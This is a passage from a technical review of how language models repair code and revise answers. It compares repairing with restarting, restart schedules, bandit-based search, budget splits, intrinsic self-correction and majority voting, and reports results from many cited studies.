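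Training may be part of the reason models change more than they need to. When Zhan and colleagues rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model only for passing tests, its pass rate rose from 36.5% to 55.1%, but its edit precision fell from 35.8% to 30.0%. It also became more likely to change programs that were already correct. A reward that also gave credit for necessary edits produced the same pass rate with an average of 3.0 changed lines instead of 13.8.

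A plain penalty for long edits is riskier. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with such a penalty in *QiMeng-PRepair*. When Zhan and colleagues tested that method on two smaller models, pass rates were 1.8 and 4.6 points lower than with the test-only reward, but on a 27-billion-parameter model the pass rate was one point higher.

### When a small edit is the better choice

A small edit is attractive when most of the program already works, because every unnecessary change can break something. Zhu and colleagues examined 530 heavily over-edited repairs that had passed their tests and found that 34.7% changed the function's return value or side effects. They also asked three developers to compare 100 pairs of working repairs. When a majority agreed on which repair was easier to review, they chose the smaller change about 95% of the time.

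Large rewrites may also hide more faults. The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports that LeetCode, a programming site that runs its own hidden tests, rejected four of 216 repairs that had passed the benchmark's tests. The rejected repairs had an average precision of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for the accepted ones, but four rejections are too few to establish a pattern.

The argument for rewriting is that a small edit can't fix a program built on the wrong approach. This may explain why Jha's results seem to conflict with the case for small edits. Jha's models were repairing their own failures, some of which may have had no small fix. The other two experiments put bugs into correct programs, so a small fix always existed. Neither of those experiments compared repairs with fresh attempts made without the old code, so they show that unnecessary edits are common and avoidable, but not that small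 edits succeed more often than regeneration.

An unrequested partial rewrite seems the hardest option to justify. The reviewer has to check a large change, and the model still had the faulty program in its prompt, which lowered the smaller models' success rates in Verma's experiments. If the old approach is wrong, it is probably better to ask for a new program without showing the model the old one.

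### What changes in a large repository

A software repository can contain thousands of files, so the first difficulty in fixing a bug is finding the right one. Regenerating a fix means discarding the failed patch and writing another against the original code, not rewriting the whole repository, so even regeneration produces a fairly local change.

Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026), in *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, gave GPT-5-mini one attempt at each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. With only the issue description, the model resolved 3.6%. Adding the files that the developers had changed raised this to 56.2%, and marking the exact lines raised it only to 56.4%. The 3.6% result makes localization look more valuable than it is, because the model was patching code it could not see.

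Agents can usually search a repository themselves, so being told where to look helps them less. *Loc2Repair* (Al Awad and Ivanov, 2026) tested three models as agents on the same 500 issues. The agents resolved 44.7% without help, about 49% when a smaller model suggested which files to look at, and 52.4% when they received the correct list. They could still edit any file, so the list guided the search without restricting the repair. With the cheaper of the two models that suggested files, average token use hardly changed, so this kind of localization is good value. The study did not test how much a second unaided attempt would have helped.

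The evidence on over-editing is also different at this scale. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* that agents' patches are harder to verify because they are consistently longer than developers' patches. To find out what the extra lines contained, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, took 7,660 successful patches from 18 recent models, undid each block of changed code in turn, and reran the tests to see whether the patch still worked without it.

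On SWE-bench Verified, the typical model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but 61% of the extra edits were tests and 13% were documentation. Of the agents' code blocks, 88.7% were needed to pass the tests, compared with 86.4% of the developers'. But the agents fell 4.5 points behind under a stricter check that also compared each block's effect with the developers' patch. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in five programming languages, most of the extra edits were code, though agents and developers had similar shares of necessary blocks.

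The severe over-editing seen in short functions therefore doesn't carry over directly to repositories, at least for patches that pass their tests. But the unnecessary code that remains is rarely harmless. Goel and colleagues found that 89% of the unneeded blocks they probed on SWE-bench Verified changed how the program behaved, for example by suppressing an error it would otherwise have reported.

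## How many repairs are worth trying before starting again?

After each failure, a system can either repair the output or start again. If the chances of success are fixed and known, it should choose the option with the higher chance of success per token. Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds 30% of the time and uses 400 tokens, while a repair succeeds 20% of the time and uses 200. The fresh attempt averages 0.75 successes per 1,000 tokens and the repair averages 1.0, so the system should try the repair first even though it fails more often.

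The order matters because the second step is needed only if the first one fails. Starting with the repair uses 200 tokens, plus an 80% chance of using another 400, for an average of 520. Starting with the fresh attempt uses 400 tokens, plus a 70% chance of using another 200, for an average of 540. Either order has a 44% chance of success.

Comparing repairs with fresh attempts has to include the tokens in the prompt as well as the output. Arimbur's repair calls used about twice as many tokens as fresh attempts. At that ratio, a repair has to be about twice as likely to succeed as a fresh attempt to be worth trying first.

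### Learning from repeated failure

Nobody knows the chance of success, p, for a new task, but each failure provides some evidence about it. If every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the start (a uniform prior), the first attempt has a 1/2 chance of success. Failures are more common on hard tasks, so each one makes a low p more likely. Under this prior, the next fresh attempt after n failures has a 1/(n + 2) chance of success, which is 1/3 after one failure, 1/4 after two and 1/5 after three.

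Suppose a repair is also available that costs the same as a fresh attempt and has a 25% chance of success regardless of earlier failures. The fresh attempt is the better choice at first and after one failure. The two are equally good after two failures, and the repair is better after three.

A steady 25% is a generous assumption, because a task that several fresh attempts fail to solve is probably hard to repair too. For İşcan's 290 hard cases, where eight attempts had failed, a uniform prior predicts that four more would include a success 31% of the time. Blind resampling and repair using the failed tests each succeeded 9% of the time, partly because success also required passing hidden tests. Even so, the uniform prior was probably too optimistic for those small models. After that many failures, a clearer request or a stronger model may help more than either kind of retry.

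### The best place to stop repairing

Comparing one repair with one fresh attempt also undervalues the fresh attempt, because the system can repair the new draft too. Suppose a draft passes 30% of the time, its first repair 40% and its second repair 10%, and each takes one model call.

| Policy | Chance that one round succeeds | Average calls per round | Average calls per success |
|---|---|---|---|
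| Draft only, then restart | 30% | 1.00 | 3.3 |
| Draft and up to one repair | 58% | 1.70 | 2.9 |
| Draft and up to two repairs | 62% | 2.12 | 3.4 |

The best policy is to repair once and, if that fails, start again. This yields 0.34 successes per call, so a second repair is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 34%, even though a draft alone succeeds only 30% of the time.

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved a general version of this result in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993). A Las Vegas algorithm always gives a correct answer but takes a random amount of time to find it. If you know the distribution of running times, always restarting at the same well-chosen cut-off minimizes the expected total time. That expected time is the average length of a run, counting only the part before the cut-off, divided by the chance that a run finishes by then. The last column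 of the table applies this formula.

They also found a schedule for people who don't know the distribution. Its run lengths are 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where every second run of a given length is followed by one twice as long. For code, this would mean two drafts with no repairs, then a draft with up to one repair, and later a draft with up to three. The expected total time exceeds the best possible by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of that best time. No other schedule can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

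The theorem assumes that runs are independent and follow the same distribution, that restarting adds no work, and that you can't tell how close an unfinished run is to success. Redrawing from a clean prompt meets the first assumption fairly well for a single task. Restarting does add work for an agent that has to repeat earlier steps. The last assumption often fails for code, because a draft that passes nine tests out of ten looks more promising than one that passes none. A false positive ends the search with a faulty program, so a correct answer is no longer guaranteed.

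### The Debugging Decay Index

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tried to measure when repair stops being useful for a given model. They ran 18 models on HumanEval, allowing each a first draft and five repairs, and fitted an exponential curve to the results:

E(t) = E₀e^(−λt)

Here E(t) is a normalised measure of how effective repair number t is, E₀ is the starting level, and λ is the rate of decay. The number of repairs before effectiveness has dropped by θ percent is

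t = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ,

rounded up. For Llama 3.1 8B, λ is 1.11. Effectiveness has halved after 0.62 repairs and dropped by 80% after 1.44, so the formula calls for a restart after one repair or two, depending on the threshold.

At a restart, the software clears the conversation and sends only the original problem. Adnan and Kuhn tested both thresholds on nine models, keeping the total at six attempts. The table shows the share of problems solved, with the calculated number of repairs before a restart in brackets.

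| Model | No restart | Restart at a 50% drop | Restart at an 80% drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 82.3% (1) | 81.7% (2) |
| Mistral Instruct | 54.3% | 62.8% (2) | 57.3% (4) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 84.1% | 92.1% (1) | 90.2% (2) |
| CodeGemma 7B | 66.5% | 72.0% (1) | 70.1% (2) |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.3% | 86.6% (1) | 85.4% (2) |
| Phi-4 14B | 93.3% | 93.9% (1) | 96.3% (3) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 94.2% | 95.1% (2) | 94.5% (4) |
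| Codestral 22B | 89.0% | 88.4% (3) | 91.5% (5) |
| Devstral 24B | 94.5% | 93.9% (2) | 95.1% (3) |

Sixteen of the 18 restart settings raised the score, and the other two lowered it by one problem each. The largest gain, for Llama 3.1 8B, was 16 problems out of 164. Some of the smaller gains may be noise. Codestral's score rose by four problems even with the later restart, which left room for at most one more attempt. Restarts did not increase token use in the two cases for which Adnan and Kuhn give figures, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2's use fell from about 108,000 tokens to 89,000.

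The evidence for restarting comes from this comparison rather than from the decay curve. The curve fits 13 of the 18 models very well, but success rates can fall from round to round even if repeated repair does no harm. In the earlier example, a model solves half of the tasks 60% of the time and never solves the rest. With fresh, independent attempts, it solves 30% of all tasks in the first round, 12% in the second and 4.8% in the third, which is an exact exponential decay with λ of about 0.92. As a share of the tasks still unsolved, its successes fall from 30% to 17% to 8%. The model is no worse at the later attempts, but the tasks that remain are mostly ones it can't solve.

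The experiment also lacks a condition with six independent drafts and no repairs, so the gains may come from repairing less rather than from restarting at the right moment. Two other results suggest this. For six of the nine models, the earlier restart did better than the later one. In Arimbur's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B solved 79.9% of the same problems with five independent drafts, close to the 82.3% it reached here with six attempts and a restart. The two set-ups differ, but independent drafts alone might have produced most of the gain. Testing the formula itself would also require restarts at other times, on problems not used to fit the curve.

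These figures also don't apply well to current models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, solved every problem within about two attempts, which left too little data to fit a curve.

### Letting drafts compete for the next call

A fixed limit on repairs gives a nearly correct draft no more attempts than a hopeless one. *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduces REx, a method that uses test results to choose which program to work on next. REx treats this choice as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Each program is a machine, or "arm", and playing it means asking the model for one repair. A blank program is also an arm, and "repairing" it means writing a fresh draft, so REx compares starting again with repairing each existing program in a single choice.

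For each program, REx keeps a range of beliefs about the chance that the next repair will work. It describes them with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/(a + b):

Beta(1 + C × h, 1 + C × (1 − h) + N)

In this formula, h is the share of tests that the program passes, N is the number of failed repairs made from it, and C sets how much weight the test results carry. For the blank program, both terms with C are zero, which leaves Beta(1, 1 + N). Its average is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on as N rises from 0, the same as under the uniform prior.

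Suppose the model has written two drafts and both have failed. Draft A passes eight of ten tests and draft B passes four. With C set to 20, a value that worked well on the harder benchmarks, one selection step might look like this:

| Option | Failed tries so far | Belief | Average | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a fresh draft | 2 | Beta(1, 3) | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Repair draft A | 0 | Beta(17, 5) | 0.77 | 0.71 |
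| Repair draft B | 0 | Beta(9, 13) | 0.41 | 0.48 |

REx draws one random number from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw, in this case draft A. This method, called Thompson sampling, usually picks the option that looks best but sometimes tries another. Here it would pick a fresh draft just under 2% of the time. If the repair of A fails, A's distribution becomes Beta(17, 6), which lowers its average to 0.74. REx also adds the repaired program as a fourth option.

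The averages are optimistic guesses used to rank the options, not measured success rates. They mean that REx tends to keep repairing a promising draft even after many failures. A would need 46 failed repairs before its average dropped to 0.25. A draft that passes no tests starts at 1/22, so a fresh draft has the higher average until 20 fresh drafts have failed. This agrees with İşcan's tentative finding that nearly correct drafts are the ones worth repairing.

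Tang and colleagues compared REx with three simpler ways of choosing repairs: always repairing the program that passes the most tests, expanding all programs level by level, and repairing a fixed number of drafts in turn. With GPT-4, REx needed about half as many calls as the best alternatives on competition problems from APPS. It needed between a half and a fifth as many on 38 problems that involve finding a loop invariant, a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats. It did not reduce the number of calls on introductory APPS problems.

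REx mostly saved model calls, and solved only modestly more problems in the end. It was also more reliable across kinds of task. Repairing a fixed number of drafts came close to REx on competition problems but finished last on loop invariants, and the best number of drafts varied with the benchmark. All three alternatives used repair, so the comparison doesn't show how much REx gains over pure resampling. REx also counts calls rather than tokens, so a repair with a long prompt counts the same as a short fresh draft.

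*A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) argues that a model may already do something like Thompson sampling when its prompt contains earlier attempts and their results, because its training data includes software histories where failed attempts come before a working solution. The evidence is indirect. Generated programs stayed varied but became more alike as feedback accumulated. Anchoring in small models is hard to reconcile with this idea, because a Thompson sampler would not retry a program known to be wrong and would be unlikely to keep producing near-copies of it. *TGPR* (2025) instead uses Thompson sampling during training to choose which programs to refine, and the trained model then answers in a single attempt.

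### Using the content of a failure

The share of tests passed is a crude guide to how close a program is to working. Two programs can pass the same number of tests when one has a single wrong line and the other has several faults that interact. *Make Every Expansion Count* (Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a small model, CodeTriage, to predict how many more repairs would be needed after each proposed edit to reach a working program. It makes this prediction from the test output, a diagnosis of the failure and a short description of the edit. The system then tries the most promising edit first.

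To train and test it, they built complete trees of repairs. Starting from a faulty program, a model proposed three edits, then three more for each resulting program that still failed, up to four levels deep. On 5,001 trees from problems kept out of training, all containing at least one fix, the methods needed these average numbers of repairs to find it:

| Method | Average repairs to first fix |
|---|---|
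| CodeTriage | 11.54 |
| AB-MCTS, another adaptive search | 14.59 |
| REx | 14.92 |
| Random choice | 16.54 |
| Always the program that passes the most tests | 17.01 |

Always working on the program with the best test results was no better than choosing at random. REx did better because it also counts failures and switches to other programs. CodeTriage's extra saving was smaller when measured in tokens, at 12% compared with REx, and smaller still with other models. Across eleven models not used in its training, CodeTriage solved an average of 84.8% of problems within 16 repairs, compared with 83.8% for REx. The two approaches performed equally well with GLM-5.2, the model that gave the best results under the older methods.

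CodeTriage cannot determine when to start again, because every search begins from a given faulty program and cannot write a fresh draft. Its search trees do show how quickly returns fall as repair continues. With Qwen3-Coder-30B, 27.4% of the starting programs had a fix among their first three repairs. Another 18.9% needed a second level of up to nine programs, 14.7% a third level of up to 27, and 11.5% a fourth of up to 81. The remaining 27.5% had no fix anywhere in the tree of up to 120 repairs. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, 54.0% had a fix at the first level and 8.4% had none in the whole tree. Sharony and colleagues did not test whether fresh drafts would have solved the cases that repair did not.

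### Dividing a fixed budget

A simpler approach is to set the number of attempts and rounds in advance. *The Art of Repair* (Vallecillos Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, 2025) allowed ten patches per bug and compared seven ways of dividing them, from ten patches at once to a chain of ten repairs. It tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of Java bugs. In this experiment, a fresh attempt means another patch for the same faulty function, not a new function written from the request.

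The models as released did better with several rounds. Llama 3.1 produced patches that passed the tests for 28 of 217 real bugs when it wrote all ten attempts at once, and for 74 when it wrote two per round over five rounds. On the other set of bugs, intermediate splits such as four, three and three gave the best average results. Models with extra training on bug fixing often got worse with more rounds, and one version of DeepSeek-Coder fell from 97 bugs to 63.

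These results probably overstate the benefit of repair, because Vallecillos Ruiz and colleagues generated the ten simultaneous patches with beam search, which returns the highest-scoring outputs found and often produces close variants of one answer. For the released models, almost all the successful patches came early in the list. Independent sampling would have been a stronger baseline for comparison with repair. Longer repair chains also needed more memory because each round added to the prompt, and repeated repairs of a single real bug could need up to 200 gigabytes of graphics memory.

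Longer chains of repairs can be worthwhile with stronger models and more detailed feedback. In *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026), models wrote programs together with mathematical proofs that the programs met their specifications. After each turn, the proof checker Lean returned its errors, and the model used its next turn to respond. For a fixed number of model calls, attempts of 6 to 16 turns each gave the best results. In a test with GPT-5, a second independent attempt became the better use of the budget once the budget exceeded 22 calls.

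A second version of the system splits a proof into parts, gives them to separate agents and tries to reuse finished parts when the program changes. With this version, continuing a single attempt worked better than starting again, up to 1,200 calls. This is probably because restarting discards proofs that Lean has already accepted, whereas a chain of failed drafts on a short function contains little worth keeping.

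### Advice to people who use coding agents

Users of coding agents have to make the same decision by judgement. In the August 2026 version of its guide to Claude Code, Anthropic recommends clearing the session after two failed corrections of the same problem and starting again with a more specific prompt that includes what the user has learned. Anthropic explains that failed approaches clutter the context window and performance worsens as the window fills. According to the guide, a clean session with a better prompt "almost always outperforms" a long one full of corrections. Users can also rewind the conversation, the code or both to an earlier point.

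The limit is higher for automated checks. A user can attach a script that keeps Claude working until a test passes, but Claude Code ends the turn after the script has blocked it from stopping eight times in a row. That limit looks like a safeguard against endless loops rather than an estimate of how many repairs are useful.

The new prompt includes a lesson from the failures, so the advice differs from blind resampling. Aphale and Singh's robot experiment supports adding a note, though not necessarily one drawn from the failure. The limit of two is harder to assess because Anthropic publishes no figures for it. Showing gpt-5.4-mini one failed attempt did not lower its success rate in Ye and colleagues' experiment, so if failed corrections harm a model of that kind, the harm must build up over several rounds.

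## Without an outside check, is it better to revise one answer or draw several?

Much of the work people give language models comes without a test. No check like `total(5)` can show that a summary misses the main point, and someone who asks for help with a maths problem rarely has the answer key. A system can still ask the model to review and improve its own answer, which researchers call intrinsic self-correction, or it can draw several answers and keep the most common one.

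### The early dispute

In 2023 Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which a model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. They reported that this improved the answers. Later that year Huang and colleagues replied with *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They found that models without outside feedback often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems and sometimes made them worse.

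Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) recall in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that some of the early gains came from experiments that used the correct answers to guide the revision, which a real user could not do. This can raise accuracy a lot without any reasoning. Suppose a model gets 60% of four-option questions right. If software reveals which answers are wrong, and the model guesses at random among the options it hasn't tried, its accuracy rises to 73% after one revision, 87% after two and 100% after three.

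Other gains came from comparing revision with a weak baseline, a single first answer, rather than one given the same budget. When Huang and colleagues compared revision with drawing several answers, drawing several worked better, according to *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026). Kamoi and colleagues also concluded in a 2024 survey that unfair evaluations had led the field to overstate what self-correction could do.

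### When a second look pays

A revision can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Let p be the share of first answers that are correct, a the share of wrong answers that revision corrects (the repair rate), and b the share of right answers that it spoils (the damage rate). The change in accuracy is then

(1 − p)a − pb,

which is positive only if p is below a/(a + b), as Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* Software that stops the revision once the answer is right sets b to zero, which is why leaked answers make revision look safe.

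Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted repairs and damage for 29 open-weight models, and Stav and colleagues did the same for five larger ones. The table shows six cases, the first four from Zhang and the last two from Stav and colleagues, with rates and break-even points calculated from their counts.

| Model and task | First answers correct | Repair rate a | Damage rate b | Break-even point | After revision |
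|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 17.4% | 35% | 19% | 65% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school maths | 79.5% | 48% | 4% | 92% | 86.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, school maths | 92.5% | 27% | 3% | 91% | 92.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, yes/no questions about a text | 89.3% | 35% | 5% | 87% | 88.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, expert exam questions | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 14% | 13.5% |

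Llama 3.1 70B corrected a third of its errors but still lost accuracy, because it started with far more right answers than wrong ones and spoiled some of them. The large gain for Llama 3.1 8B may have come mostly from the second call making up for a poor first prompt, since a first score of 17.4% is very low for this model on school maths.

Claude Haiku's two results show how much the task matters. In the first task, the model has to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. These are hard to find but easy to check, so the model can check its own answers, and it turned no right answers into wrong ones. On the exam questions, where it had no such check, it abandoned 77% of its right answers, probably because many had been lucky guesses. Its small net gain there could easily be chance.

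The same pattern appeared within BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Stav and colleagues had two models rate how easily someone could check the answers to each task, and revision raised accuracy more on tasks rated easier to check. However, they compared each revision only with the model's first answer, so drawing several fresh answers might have brought the same gain.

Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of Zhang's 28 settings on yes/no questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on problems about cause and correlation. Zhang also gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same yes/no answers. All five lowered average accuracy, with the neutral wording lowering it least. Wordings that pushed the model to switch its answer spoiled more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones.

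A system could also revise only the answers that look doubtful. Zhang trained classifiers to identify these answers from signals such as the model's confidence in its first answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on the yes/no questions, revising everything cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on the causal problems, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but revising selectively lost the whole gain because the classifier blocked the revisions. Zhang treats these results as exploratory, partly because the saved records don't establish that every classifier was tested on fresh questions.

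### What training has changed

Researchers responded to the early failures by training models to correct themselves. SCoRe in 2024 and S²R in 2025 taught models to check and revise their answers using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, now routinely check and revise during the first attempt. Gu and colleagues note that these models often write "wait" and then correct themselves.

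A second pass therefore has to improve on an answer that the model has already revised. The reasoning models in Zhang's study seldom changed right answers to wrong ones, with damage rates of about 3% to 4% in the cases with detailed counts. Their training may explain this, but Zhang did not compare the same model before and after it. The results for Phi-4-reasoning-plus are also hard to interpret. Zhang's limit of 1,024 tokens cut off the working for about half of its first answers, so the revision step partly just gave the model more time to think.

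Better models also have less to gain. At a first-try accuracy of 95%, revision helps only if the repair rate is more than 19 times the damage rate. The remaining errors may also be harder to fix. According to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Li (2026) found that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones, because stronger models make deeper errors. In the study by Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gained only 1.4 points from a starting score of 80.9% on the open-ended tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

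*More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy in small models, including reasoning models. Hard problems may cause both the long revisions and the errors, so this doesn't show that the extra length lowered accuracy.

### Repeated bug-fixing with no test

One revision can do only limited damage, but some coding systems keep asking a model to look for bugs until it finds none. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, studied this loop with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They started with correct and incorrect C++ programs that people had submitted for 20 competition problems. In each round, the model saw only the current program and a warning that it might or might not contain bugs. They used hidden tests to track whether the program was correct, but never showed the model the results.

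A simple model shows where such a loop leads. Suppose every program is either correct or incorrect, and that a and b stay the same in every round. If x is the share of programs that are correct now, the share after another round is

x(1 − b) + (1 − x)a.

The first term counts the correct programs that survive, and the second counts the incorrect ones that the model repairs. The share stops changing when damage and repair balance, so that xb = (1 − x)a, which gives

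x = a/(a + b).

This is the same ratio as the break-even point for a single revision. On average, another round helps when the current share is below this ratio and does harm when it is above. The final share doesn't depend on the starting share. As long as a + b is less than 1, the gap between the current share and the final one is multiplied by 1 − a − b each round, so it shrinks.

Wang-Lin and colleagues tested two ways of editing. The model either rewrote the whole file or replaced one block of code to fix the most important bug it could find. The table gives the rates for Gemini under greedy decoding and the long-run share they imply.

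| Starting programs | Type of edit | Repair rate a | Damage rate b | Long-run share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | Whole file | 0.101 | 0.073 | 58% |
| Incorrect | Local | 0.023 | 0.261 | 8% |
| Correct | Whole file | 0.040 | 0.165 | 20% |
| Correct | Local | 0.062 | 0.293 | 17% |

At the rates in the first row, if all the programs start out incorrect, 10% would be correct after one round, 36% after five and 49% after ten. With local edits, the share of correct programs would never exceed 8%.

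These shares are illustrations rather than forecasts, because real programs differ in how easy they are to repair or damage. If the two-state model were accurate, whole-file editing would lead to the same share from either starting point, but the table gives 58% and 20%. Using average rates for such a mix of programs can give the wrong long-run share. Suppose half the programs have a repair rate of 0.2, the other half can't be repaired, and both have a damage rate of 0.05. The average rates are 0.1 and 0.05, which imply a long-run share of 67%. But the first half would settle at 80% and the second at zero, so the overall share would be 40%.

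Even so, the measured rates don't support continuing the loop. Wang-Lin and colleagues report 16 pairs of repair and damage rates, covering both models, both types of edit, both starting points and two temperatures. The damage rate was higher in 15 of them. The exception was Gemini's whole-file editing of incorrect programs under greedy decoding.

Many of the loops also never reached a program that the model left unchanged. Under greedy decoding, the same program always produces the same edit, so once a program reappears, the sequence repeats forever. In one example, Gemini removed a "+ 1" from a length calculation in one round and put it back in the next, with a new explanation each time. Some cycles alternated between a correct program and an incorrect one, so whether the final program worked depended on when the loop stopped.

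Local edits led to more and longer cycles than whole-file edits. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model rewriting the whole file can keep the code's logic consistent, while a model fixing one bug at a time has to compensate for each change in later rounds. Small edits may be easier for a person to review, but this helps little when the loop has no reviewer.

Making the model less likely to edit did not solve the problem. The researchers found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that tracked whether the model judged a program to be buggy. When they weakened this pattern, the model stopped editing entirely, which left every correct program intact but fixed none of the incorrect ones.

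The experiment was harder than most real debugging because the prompt did not describe the problem the program should solve, so the model had to infer it from code that might be wrong. Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and current models may have much better rates. The formula would still be a rough guide for them. A loop with no test needs a damage rate well below its repair rate, or a limit on the number of rounds.

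### How majority voting works

Drawing several answers avoids the risk that revision will spoil a good one, but it requires a way to choose among them. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, picks the final answer that occurs most often. If a model is right 60% of the time and its draws are independent, most of three answers are right 64.8% of the time, and most of nine are right 73% of the time.

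Voting can also make things worse. If the model is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise, a majority vote among three draws is right only 35% of the time. If the wrong answers are scattered, the right one can win without a majority. More draws make the model's most common answer more likely to win, which helps if that answer is right, but a misreading that the model repeats on most draws will also win the vote.

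The method also needs answers that software can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two good essays won't match word for word, so for outputs like these, a model or a person has to pick the best draft.

### Two experiments with opposite results

Researchers call independent draws parallel sampling and a chain of revisions sequential sampling. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) compared the two methods on maths problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and on graduate-level science questions. They tested five open-weight models with three, six or nine attempts. Revision won in 43 of the 45 comparisons, tied in one and lost in one. The widest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B, given six attempts, scored 76.7% with revision and 30.0% with independent draws.

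Gu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with reasoning models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 families. On AIME 2025 and on programming problems, drawing independent answers worked better than revising one when both methods produced the same number of solutions.

Both experiments used AIME 2025, so a difference in task can't explain the conflict. The exam has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by 3.3 percentage points, but a gap of 14 problems is unlikely to be due to chance.

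The rule for choosing the final answer doesn't explain it either. In their main results, Sharma and Chopra give more weight to answers that the model wrote with more confidence. For 30 of the comparisons, they also report simple majority voting over the revised answers, and revision still wins 24, ties three and loses three against the published figures for independent draws. Gu and colleagues also tried majority voting over their chains of revisions, and it brought no improvement on AIME.

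Prompt wording seems an equally poor explanation. Sharma and Chopra told the model to review its reasoning and look for gaps or errors. Gu and colleagues tried a similar instruction on AIME, which did worse than a plain "Please re-answer." If wording were decisive, Sharma and Chopra's prompt should have hurt revision.

The experiments do differ in other ways.

| | Sharma and Chopra | Gu and colleagues |
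|---|---|---|
| Better on AIME 2025 | Revision | Independent draws |
| Models | Mostly instruction-tuned | Reasoning |
| Limit per attempt | 4,096 tokens | About 32,000 tokens, or no set limit |
| Carried into the next attempt | The earlier reasoning | Earlier solutions, with the working removed or summarised |
| Matched between strategies | Maximum output tokens | Number of solutions |

The token limit is the most plausible cause. A hard AIME problem can need more than 4,096 tokens of working. An independent attempt that reaches the limit may end without an answer, and the next attempt starts from scratch. A revision can continue from the earlier reasoning, so six short revisions can work like one long attempt. Sharma and Chopra excluded missing answers from the vote and required at least two valid ones, which would further disadvantage independent draws if many of them reached the limit.

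The size of the gaps fits this explanation. Averaged over the published results, revision led by about 32 points for the two Qwen3 models on AIME and by 9 points for the other three models. On the science questions, which probably need less working, the average lead was 4.5 points. Sharma and Chopra also varied the total budget from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens for one model on the science questions, and revision stayed ahead by 6.6 to 8.9 points. But several attempts had to share each budget, and even the largest budget was half what Gu and colleagues typically allowed for one attempt.

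Neither experiment tested the token limit directly, for example by giving a single attempt all 24,576 tokens that Sharma and Chopra split across six. If that attempt had matched the six revisions, their result would be due to having more tokens to reason with rather than to looking back at an answer. The experiments also used different types of model, which could explain the difference in their results.

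### Why revision fell behind with more room

Gu and colleagues first tested whether prompt length could explain their result, since the prompt grows as earlier solutions accumulate. Adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code to programming problems made little difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the problems without the extra code and 63.2% with all 32,000 tokens.

The contents of the earlier solutions seem to matter more. When Gemini could see them, it used far fewer thinking tokens, averaging under 2,000 by the later rounds of the longest chains. Its programs also became more alike. Their average similarity, on a measure where 1 means identical in meaning, was 0.96 for revisions and 0.88 for independent draws. In one maths example, Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer twice in a row, with nearly the same argument.

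This is the same anchoring that Verma measured in small coding models, but here it appears in reasoning models that were not told their first attempt had failed. Gu and colleagues found attention heads (the parts of the network that draw on earlier text) in Qwen3-14B that repeated patterns from the previous solutions, whether those solutions were right or wrong.

Some of the gap may come from how the experiment matched budgets. The model thought less when revising, so eight revisions used less computation than eight independent draws. For a user, though, that is part of the problem, since the model could have thought for longer but didn't.

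### Evidence from newer models

Yang and colleagues more recently compared the two approaches on 60 competition maths problems, with a limit of 131,072 tokens for a single answer. One method drew three answers and had the same model choose among them. The other had the model criticise its answer and revise it if it found a fault. Both methods could use up to four times the single-answer limit.

Drawing three answers raised average accuracy across five models by 4.0 points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 7.7. Revision raised accuracy by 0.8 points on the only two models with enough context to run it. Across those two models, drawing three answers gained five correct answers out of 120, while revision gained one.

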